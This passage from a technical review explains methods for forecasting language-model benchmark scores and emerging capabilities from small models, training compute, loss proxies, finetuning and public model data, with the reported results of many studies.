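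Pass rates rose at very different speeds on different questions in the same test. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the one with 1.5 billion parameters. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 0.8% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore fitted a separate curve to each question. A single curve for the whole test would have given 6.55% in the first row of the table. For questions with too few successes to fit, they used the model's loss on a correct solution instead, so their best forecast relied partly on a second kind of proxy.

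Lucky guesses are a serious problem when measuring very low pass rates. A model that can't identify a film from emojis will still sometimes output "it", which is also a film title. Small and large models passed such questions about equally often, so the team removed 9 of its 50 Emoji Movie questions. PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses would hide any slight improvement.

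Hu and colleagues found that the formula failed on five of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On those five, the pass rate rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. They showed that a chain of reasoning steps would have the opposite effect, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole chain. They favor the explanation that a model has several internal mechanisms for a task, and that one which starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over. This fits the curves, but they had only 20 questions per task and call their own check superficial. If they are right, even very precise measurements of a small model could miss the mechanism that matters later.

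On the remaining three tasks, at least one of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. Its true pass rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 3 in 100,000, and this result provides no trend to extrapolate.

So many attempts are rarely affordable when the task is a long one for an AI agent, so evaluators may divide it into milestones and test each separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) works out how much a record of nothing but failures can rule out. The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress. If it has to pass k milestones, each with a small probability p, and gets B attempts, its chance of finishing is about

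Bp^k if every failure sends it back to the start, and (Bp)^k / k! if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

For three milestones, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the chance is 1 in 10 million in the first case and about 1 in 6,000 in the second.

An average pass rate can also mislead evaluators about how many problems a model will solve given many attempts. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test, while another has a 2% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Both average 1%, but with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the first would solve nearly all of them and the second could never solve more than half. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods for estimating success over many attempts from a limited number of samples were often very inaccurate. It got closer to the true values by varying the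 number of samples per problem and estimating how pass rates differ between problems.

### The probability of a correct solution

An evaluator can measure the model's loss on a correct solution without sampling any answers. Researchers also use this loss to forecast benchmark scores, first predicting the loss from training compute and then the score from the loss.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) compared this loss with the usual scores. For each measure, it divided the differences between models by the random variation during training. On the maths test GSM8K, this ratio rose from 1.2 with the usual score to 7.0 with the loss. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, it rose from 2.0 to 41.8. Using the loss also reduced the error in forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 73% of benchmarks.

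A more stable formula doesn't necessarily produce a better forecast. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted the pass rate of the largest Pythia model from models trained with less compute. Forecasts based on training compute were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. A formula linking pass rates to the probability of a reference solution was much more stable on GSM8K, where its constants barely changed even when the models in the fit had used 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, a harder test, the constants were stable only down to about 100 times less compute. Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate. A forecaster using reference solutions would also have to predict the probability that the large model will assign to them.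 Schaeffer and colleagues say it isn't obvious why the probability of one particular solution predicts pass rates so well when a problem may have many valid ones.

Whether a model's loss on a written solution shows progress depends heavily on how the solution is worded. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 drifted downwards during pretraining while larger models improved, but its loss on the reference solutions fell smoothly. On tests whose reference answers were unlike ordinary pretraining text, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. So they had a frontier model write out its reasoning for each question and measured the small model's loss on that reasoning. The final version, rBridge, gives more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about, so that a key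 step in the argument counts for more than a line break.

They then fitted curves to predict the scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models from measurements of the small model trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on training stages left out of the fit.

| Measured on the 1-billion model | 13-billion target | 32-billion target |
|---|---|---|
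| Accuracy | 3.7 | 19.8 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, weighted (rBridge) | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the choice of text, and the weighting added little. These errors are smaller than a real forecaster should expect, because the fits used the large models' scores at most stages of training. Koh and colleagues came closer to a real forecast when they applied curves fitted on one pretraining dataset to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. Four of the five predictions were within 1.5 points of the true score. The fifth, for CommonsenseQA, was 54.3%, while the true score was 44.6%.

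rBridge did much worse at comparing models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used it to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.33, about the same as the 0.36 for ordinary loss on web pages. They replaced it with 80 statistics, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely. No single statistic worked well everywhere. A combination chosen on four tests, for which they knew the scores, reached 0.81 on the two they had held back.

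Patel and colleagues also tried to predict the later accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model during training. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 steps and checked the predictions at 1.4 million. Their proxy had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for loss on web pages and 5.5 for compute. But it was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and on one it missed by 6.9 points where compute was almost exactly right. All ten were fairly easy multiple-choice tests, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the proxy would predict hard reasoning or work by agents.

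These proxies are more convincing for choosing training data. Patel and colleagues used tiny models, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the full-size run, to rank 25 candidate datasets, and they ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly. A developer can use that ranking without knowing when any ability will appear.

A model can also get better at following a solution without getting better at producing one. When it predicts each token of an expert's solution, it sees the correct work up to that point, so it never has to choose an approach or recover from its own mistake. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided 354 maths problems into intermediate steps and tested six models on both the steps and the whole problems. Depending on the model, on 33–48% of the problems it solved every step separately but failed the whole problem, even when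 given a list of the steps and all their answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered this to 24–37%. The share would be smaller on an ordinary test, because Wang and colleagues had selected problems on which a small model solved the steps but failed the whole. Still, a forecaster who tracked only the steps would have been too optimistic about many of these problems.

### Finetuning as a probe

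Sometimes a finer score also stays flat before a sudden improvement. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) still found sudden improvements on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when measuring the probability of the correct answer. To predict such jumps, the researchers train small models on the task itself and see how much of this training the models need before they improve.

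They used copies of the OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during pretraining. After finetuning on GSM8K, weaker copies began to solve problems that they had failed with only a few examples in the prompt. The more examples the team used for finetuning, the weaker the model that could begin to succeed. Snell and colleagues describe a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, and fit

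score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, B is the score before that, and A is the slope afterwards. E depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

E = k (ln D)^α + C

Suppose that models start to improve at a loss of 2.10 with 4,096 finetuning examples, at 2.05 with 1,024 and at 2.00 with 256. If every fourfold cut in examples keeps lowering this threshold by 0.05, it will be 1.85 with four examples. A prompt might contain about that many, so 1.85 is the forecast threshold for models without finetuning.

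Snell and colleagues fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter model, which was at or near chance on all four of their tasks, and tested it on the larger models. It predicted furthest ahead on MMLU, where the first model to beat chance used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, such a method would give five to eleven months' warning.

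They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. That margin is generous, since in their own conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, a 0.15 fall in loss corresponds to going from 70 billion parameters to 325 billion. Many forecasts were well within the margin, but one for GSM8K failed even though another, made with weaker models, succeeded.

The LLaMA 2 figure comes from a forecast for APPS, a programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model.

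The fitted law matters as well as the finetuning. When Koh and colleagues used a finetuned small model's score to predict a larger model's without the fitted law, the average error on the four tests they tried was 5.1 points, slightly larger than the error from the score without finetuning.

Finetuning also requires more preparation than the other proxies, because the forecaster needs a training set for the task. The smallest useful subsets in these experiments had a few hundred examples, and collecting that many expert demonstrations of a dangerous capability could itself be hazardous. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. Finetuning may speed up a change already under way in the model, or bring out an ability that was already there.

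### Signs inside the network

A forecaster can also look for early signs of a capability in a model's internal activity. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the correct output from this activity in small models. On all eight tasks, the classifiers succeeded before the models could produce the answer themselves. But a classifier can learn part of the task on its own, so its success doesn't prove that the model can use the information.

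A known precursor is stronger evidence. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction heads rely on an earlier head, and when that head formed predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical lead of about 15% of training. Howe recorded the predictions before collecting the data, which most work on internal signs has not done. Zhao and colleagues found that identical training runs can succeed or fail by chance, and Howe's method deals with this by tracking each run individually. But it gives warning only once a run has begun, and only for an ability whose precursor is already known.

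### Abilities nobody has thought to test

PassUntil requires a task and a quick way to check the answers. Checking is easy for a program with automatic tests, but very hard for a plan that would take months to carry out. Measuring loss on a solution requires a person or a stronger model to write a good solution first, and finetuning requires hundreds of them. All of these methods can be used only for abilities that someone has already identified.

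Using easier tasks as substitutes doesn't remove the difficulty. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for simple tasks on which small models' results correlated with abilities that appeared later. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, though not impossible to predict. But to choose the simple tasks, Zhang and colleagues needed stronger models' results on the target ability. Howe also tested a group of internal probes that needed no labelled answers. These might have been a step towards detecting unnamed abilities, but they failed on new data.

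Ordinary use of a model produces many samples. If users try a task a million times and the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the records will contain about 100 successes, but someone has to recognise them. Once a stronger model has made the ability obvious, researchers can write a test for it and run it on saved copies of the weaker models to see whether they were already improving. The results may help researchers forecast the next model's performance, but they come too late to forecast the stronger model's.

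## How is a benchmark score predicted from training compute?

If small models already score above chance on a benchmark, a developer can try to forecast a larger model's score before training it. Developers usually do this in two stages, first predicting the larger model's task loss (its loss on the correct answers) and then converting that loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this the traditional approach.

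### The two stages

The developer first trains a set of small models with the same recipe and data as the planned one, varying the number of parameters N and training tokens D. After measuring each model's task loss L, the developer fits the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for ordinary text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A second formula links task loss to the score. Weak models guess and strong ones approach 100%, so most developers fit an S-shaped curve:

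accuracy = c + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score of a model with very high loss, usually close to chance, and h is how far the score can rise above c. L₀ is the loss at which the score has made half of that rise, and k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. To forecast the score, the developer puts the planned model's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

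Suppose that the fits for a four-option test, with N and D in billions, are

L = 0.50 + 0.20/N^0.25 + 0.40/D^0.25

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.70)))

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 16 billion | 0.90 | 34% |
| Medium | 4 billion | 64 billion | 0.78 | 48% |
| Planned | 16 billion | 256 billion | 0.70 | 62.5% |

Suppose the first formula is slightly off, and the planned model's true loss is 0.72 instead of the predicted 0.70. Its accuracy will be 58.8%, nearly 4 points below the prediction, even though the error in the loss is less than 3%. At its steepest, the curve changes by hk/4 per unit of loss, which is 0.75 × 10 / 4 = 1.875 here, or 3.75 points for an error of 0.02. Lower on the curve, at a loss of 0.90, the same error would change the score by only 1.5 points.

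The second formula can be wrong too. If the true midpoint is 0.68 instead of 0.70, the planned model will score 55.1% and the forecast will be more than 7 points too high. If it is 0.72, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

Errors of this size in the first stage are normal. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several loss formulas to low-compute training runs and tested them on 112 high-compute ones. For runs with a near-optimal balance of parameters and data, the standard formula missed the loss by 3.47% on average, and a new one missed it by 0.88%. In the example above, errors of those sizes would shift the score by about 4.6 and 1.2 points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found the same problem when it used two-stage prediction as a baseline. The S-shaped curve fitted well, but when enough of the larger models were held out, the predicted losses were inaccurate, which made the accuracy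 forecasts poor.

### Forecasting an average

The most accurate early forecast was of an average over many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They used loss on general web text in place of task loss, and an exponential in place of the S-shaped curve:

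error rate = ε − k e^(−γL)

They fitted the constants ε, k and γ to six small models, then forecast the average error rate on 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as training all six small models together. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true error rate for a model trained on one dataset, and by 0.14% and 2.94% for models trained on the other two. For a smaller model trained on far more text, it was off by 3.6%, or 1.4 percentage points if the model got 40% of questions wrong.

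Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the dataset. If a model actually gets 30% of the questions wrong, an 82% error means a forecast of about 55% or 5%. Averaging over tasks can largely cancel such errors, but it can also hide real surprises. If one of the 17 tasks had jumped by 50 points, the average would have moved by only about 3.

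The choice of tasks also made prediction easier. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance, which excludes most tasks where performance jumps suddenly at a larger scale. Lourie and colleagues found that performance did not improve predictably on most of the full set of 46 tasks.

Predicting error from loss needed larger models than predicting loss did. Gadre and colleagues could predict loss to within 0.7% using 300 times less compute than the target. But when they dropped the largest of the six models (1.4 billion parameters) from the fit between loss and error, the best forecast went from being 0.05% off to 10.64% off.

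### The forecast for Llama 3

Meta used the two-stage method on a far larger model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a forecast for the 405-billion-parameter model, which took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta's small models used between 6×10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, so the target used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of them. For each compute budget, Meta trained models of several sizes and found the best balance of parameters and data. It then fitted a straight line between compute and the loss on correct answers to ARC Challenge, the set of school science questions. To convert that loss into accuracy, it fitted an S-shaped curve. The forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

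This is an impressive result for such a long extrapolation, though Meta shows it only for ARC Challenge. Two things made the forecast easier. First, Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the second stage, and the largest of those had used about a fiftieth of the target's compute, so the curve between loss and accuracy had to be extrapolated much less far than the one between compute and loss. Second, Llama 3 scored 96.9% after post-training, so the base model was probably near the top of the accuracy curve, where an error in the loss hardly changes the score.

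Using Llama 2 models was a risk because they had a different tokenizer and different training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the data can greatly change the relation between losses. These differences don't seem to have mattered much here.

### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed public test, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They wanted to forecast scores on individual benchmarks using very little compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute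 of the two targets combined. By the 6ND formula, the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

For the second stage, the team used about 1,400 saved copies of the ladder models, smoothed out the noise between neighbouring copies, and added one artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy. That point keeps the curve from going wrong on benchmarks where every small model scores poorly, but it requires assuming that accuracy reaches 100% at zero loss.

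The table shows how far off the forecasts were. The last column gives the steepest slope of each fitted curve, in points of accuracy per 0.01 of loss.

| Benchmark | Error in loss, 7B | Error in score, 7B (points) | Error in score, 13B (points) | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
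| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 5.2 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 10.4 | 11.1 | 1.2 |

The first four forecasts are accurate enough to be useful. HellaSwag has by far the steepest curve, but its score forecast was still accurate because its predicted loss was almost exactly right. CommonsenseQA had a large error in loss but only a modest one in score, because its curve is shallow. On ARC-Challenge, the first stage predicted too high a loss and the second gave too low a score for any given loss, so both errors lowered the forecast. The 7B forecast was about 51%, and the model scored about 62%. The test has 1,172 questions, too many for sampling error to explain the gap.

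Errors in the two stages also cancelled. On BoolQ, which the team left out of its main results because it was noisy, the predicted loss was off by 11.4% but the predicted score by only 1.8%. An accurate forecast on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that both stages work.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried general loss on web text as the middle step. This cut the forecast errors on ARC-Challenge to 0.9 and 2.5 points but made the forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag worse. A forecaster would have to choose between task loss and general loss before seeing the actual score. To identify unreliable forecasts, they suggest checking how much the task loss fluctuates between the last saved copies of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the second-stage error, but the correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, where both were very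 large. The check may therefore catch an extreme case but probably not an error like the one on ARC-Challenge.

Reducing the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's compute raised the error of the MMLU forecast from 1.3% to about 12% of the true score. Even for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with nearly 600 times the compute of the ladder's largest model, the full ladder gave forecasts within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

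Researchers were still planning runs this way in 2026. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a study of models that grow during training, fitted a version of Meta's method to runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The researchers then trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest run, and its loss on correct answers and combined benchmark score both fell on the predicted curves. From the same fits, they expected that a model with 7.4 billion parameters could match the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. *Hinted Scaling Laws* also cites Held's 2026 forecast for a series of models called the Delphi ladder. The forecast combined a scaling law for loss with a fit to other developers' models.

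### Predicting the score in one step

The middle step is not strictly necessary. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from training compute C. They first rescaled it so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a four-option test, an accuracy of 62.5% gives Q = 0.5. For models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they found that

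−ln Q = A / C^α

This is the same shape that Hu, Liu and colleagues used for pass rates, with compute in place of parameters.

The Apple team fitted A and α to runs of up to 6×10²¹ FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter, and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula with a bend in it was more accurate on half of the benchmarks but slightly less accurate on average. The team also replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and data so that they could forecast scores for models with different ratios of the two, and the average error was 1.8 points.

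On the same models, the one-step law had an average error of 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors compounding from one stage to the next. That is plausible, but their two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so part of the problem may be that the curves had the wrong shape. The comparison also doesn't show that the one-step law would predict better than a ladder when extrapolating by a factor of 80 or 200, because nobody tested it that far.

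Bhagia and colleagues had tried a one-step formula on their ladder and got average errors of more than 30 points. The Apple team's law probably did better because it has only two constants. Bhagia and colleagues had to fit seven constants to the final scores of 16 models, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not depend on model size at all. The Apple team also had many more models.

A one-step law can also fail on a different model family. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) multiplied a term that rises with compute by one that rises with prompt length, because solved examples in the prompt can improve scores. They fitted the law to 12 versions of the two smaller Llama 2 models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with about five times as much compute, the predictions were within about 3 points on all three kinds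 of task. Compute does not measure the quality of the training data, however, and for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the prediction for common-sense questions was 26 points too low.

### A network trained on past curves

All these methods assume that a score follows a curve of some fixed shape. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues instead train a small neural network to learn the shapes from other people's training runs. The network has 19.5 million parameters and was trained on 9,504 accuracy curves, from 144 runs tested on 66 tasks each. It predicts a model's accuracy on a task for the rest of a run from the accuracy during the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigns at that point to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

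The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The S-shaped curves had the advantage of using the model's true future loss, which removed any first-stage error, but the network had data on the particular run's early progress. Those early data seem to matter most, because a version of the network with no information about loss still achieved about 90% of the improvement.

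The network also gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. Ranges this accurate are useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run. The network worked on 13 tasks left out of its training and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model in its training data had 1 billion.

But this method, like the training-time test by Patel and colleagues, requires the developer to start the large run before getting a prediction, and it predicts scores only at up to five times the compute already used. A developer can therefore use it to decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to pay for one. It has also been trained only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, so its accuracy on written solutions or programs is unknown.

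### Breakthroughs the small models don't show

| Method | Main assumption | Target's compute relative to the largest model in the fit | What it needs before a steep rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Average error depends on general loss | 24 to 32 times | Small models well above chance |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | An S-shaped curve, shared by two generations of models | 3,800 times for loss, about 50 for accuracy | Older models already past the rise |
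| Bhagia and colleagues | An S-shaped curve for each benchmark | 80 to 200 times | Small models partway up the curve |
| Krajewski and colleagues | A power law in compute | Up to 6.7 times | Scores at least 5 points above chance |
| Hu and colleagues | New curves resemble past ones | 5 times the part of the run already seen | Similar rises in past runs |

An S-shaped curve can describe a breakthrough, but it is hard to fit one before the rise. Suppose that every small model has a task loss of 0.90 or more and scores 25% on a four-option test. A curve with a steepness of 40 and a midpoint of 0.70 fits these scores to within a thirtieth of a percentage point, and so does one with a midpoint of 0.60, so the scores give no reason to prefer either curve. Yet for a large model with a loss of 0.65, the first curve predicts a score of 91% and the second predicts 34%.

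The one-step law has the same weakness. Its curve is nearly flat at first and then climbs, but Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Of these methods, only the neural network could have learned what tends to follow a flat stretch. But the runs it was trained on were all small, so they probably contained few examples of difficult abilities appearing late.

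The ladder forecasts in the table above come from tests in which the evaluator compares the model's loss on the text of each option. Most developers instead list the options in the prompt and have the model choose a letter. In that format, the ladder models scored at chance, as did the two target models early in their training. Each target's accuracy then rose rapidly on every benchmark at about the same time, around step 70,000 of 928,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 of 596,000 for the 13B model. By the 6ND formula, both rises came at about 1.2 to 1.3×10²² FLOP, more than six times the compute of the largest ladder model.

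No S-shaped curve could fit all of that rise. Bhagia and colleagues could make a forecast only after the rise had ended, by fitting the curve to later checkpoints of the target models themselves. Their MMLU predictions were within 0.4 points of the final scores, but by then the 13B model had used a quarter of its training compute and the 7B model about half.

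## What can be predicted from models that others have trained?

A ladder of small models costs far less than the large model it forecasts, but many researchers can't afford even that. Hundreds of language models are public, however, and evaluators have already run many of them on the same benchmarks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen used public models from several families to fit benchmark scores directly to training compute C. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write this kind of law as

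score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a + b log C))

where c allows for guessing. In Owen's best versions, the constants a and b are the same for every family, so any two models with the same training compute get the same forecast.

Models from different developers can perform very differently for the same amount of training compute. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, used about 15 times as much compute as the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, yet it scored 31% on MMLU and the Qwen model scored 47%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) report these figures in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, where they replace compute with a measure of capability calculated from each model's benchmark scores. They call the result an observational scaling law because it can be fitted to observations of existing models without training new ones.

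### From eight scores to three

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the eight scores contain much of the same information. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

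The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first is roughly an overall average, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. A single number would have missed differences like those between StarCoderBase, a model trained on code, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which used about as much compute. StarCoderBase scored 34% on the programming problems in HumanEval, against 13% for Llama 2, but only 47% on HellaSwag, against 78%.

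The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because eight benchmarks can have at most eight components. The team also didn't rescale the scores, so benchmarks on which models differ widely have more influence on it.

If S is the list of a model's component values, the law has two parts:

S = θ log C + ν

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·S + α))

Each model family has its own constants θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The constants β and α depend on the task and are the same for all families. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

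### Two families on one curve

Suppose capability is a single number, S, and C is training compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. For family A, S = log₁₀ C. Family B needs ten times as much compute to reach the same capability, so S = log₁₀ C − 1. For both families, accuracy on some task is 1 / (1 + e^−(2S − 4)).

| Training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | S, family A | Accuracy, family A | S, family B | Accuracy, family B |
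|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12% | 0 | 2% |
| 100 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 88% | 2 | 50% |

The two families form separate curves when plotted against compute, and a single curve fitted to all six models would be wrong about both, but all six lie on one curve when plotted against S. Family A's largest model extends that curve above S = 2, which no model in family B has reached. If the next B model has S = 3, the forecast is 88%.

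To find that S, though, someone has to train the model and run the standard benchmarks on it, or assume that family B will keep improving at the same rate.

### Tasks that had been called emergent

Ruan and colleagues tested the law on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' catalogue. They converted capability back into compute by asking how much a Llama 2 model would have needed to match each model. The fitted formulas imply these figures:

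| Task | Llama 2 compute for 50% accuracy (FLOP) | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4×10²² | 6 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1×10²³ | 95 times |
| Unscrambling words | 1.1×10²⁴ | 160 times |
| Answering questions in Persian | 4.3×10²⁴ | 78 times |

Subtraction performance rises steeply even on this scale. The other three improve over roughly two orders of magnitude, and their improvement could look abrupt in a family with only a few widely spaced models.

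For the two language tasks, the team fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested them on 30 that had used more. Many of the 47 were already nearly perfect on the arithmetic tasks, which made prediction trivial, so for those tasks the team lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate capability. The forecasts were accurate on all four tasks, and much better than forecasts from compute. They were noticeably off on another task, transliterating English into phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the standard benchmarks measured the skills it needs.

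Compute alone did give fair predictions of one score, the average over the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

Unusually for this field, the team published its formulas in May 2024 and committed to checking them on later models, so it could not have adjusted the curves after seeing those models' results. By September, there were 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts matched the results well on the four tasks but were somewhat inaccurate on GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting. However, each forecast used the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the team was predicting one score from others after the model had been trained.

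These curves, like the S-shaped curves fitted to small models, require some models that have started to improve. Few of the models in the fit scored above chance on the Persian questions, and the uncertainty range was wider.

### Agents and chain-of-thought prompting

The method doesn't require a model's compute, so it also works for models whose developers keep that figure secret. Ruan and colleagues used it on two collections of tasks for AI agents, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted the curves to weaker models and accurately predicted GPT-4's score on both and Claude 2's on AgentBench. The programming score had a large weight in both formulas.

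This is weak evidence, because the team held out only one or two models on each test. When it held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead of 10%, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

The same approach can forecast how much a prompting technique will help. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with direct answers and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompting. For a model equivalent to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the predicted scores are 6% with direct answers and 17% with chain-of-thought prompting, rising to 17% and 61% for a model with ten times the compute. Wei and colleagues had called chain-of-thought prompting emergent because it helped only large models. In these fits, its benefit grows with scale because the two smooth curves have different slopes.

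### Forecasting a model before training

To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a researcher has to know how efficient its family is. Ruan and colleagues' version allows each family its own slope and starting point, which are hard to estimate from the three to five models that most families contain. *Sloth* assumes instead that families differ only in their starting point. Each of a few underlying skills follows

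skill = a + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ log N log D

where N is parameters and D is training tokens. The constant a is specific to the family, and the others are the same for all families. One small model is then enough to place a new family.

In the invented example, the smallest B model has S = 0. If B improves as fast as A, a B model with a thousand times the compute will have S = 3 and score 88%. If B's true slope is only 0.8, it will have S = 2.4 and score 69%. The shared slope makes the forecast possible, but any error in the slope causes an error in S that grows with the distance of the extrapolation.

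Maia Polo and colleagues tested *Sloth* on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, using only the smallest model from the family they were predicting. It often did better than laws based on compute alone, including one like Owen's. *Sloth* also treats parameters and data separately, and the fits suggest that reasoning depends mostly on model size, while knowledge depends on both size and data. Instruction tuning strongly affected instruction following but had mixed effects on reasoning. For AgentBench, the team had to drop the separate starting points to avoid overfitting, so agent performance remained harder to predict.

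*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* forecasts what good post-training can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. Using about 7,000 public models, it estimates the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models scoring below the estimates stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

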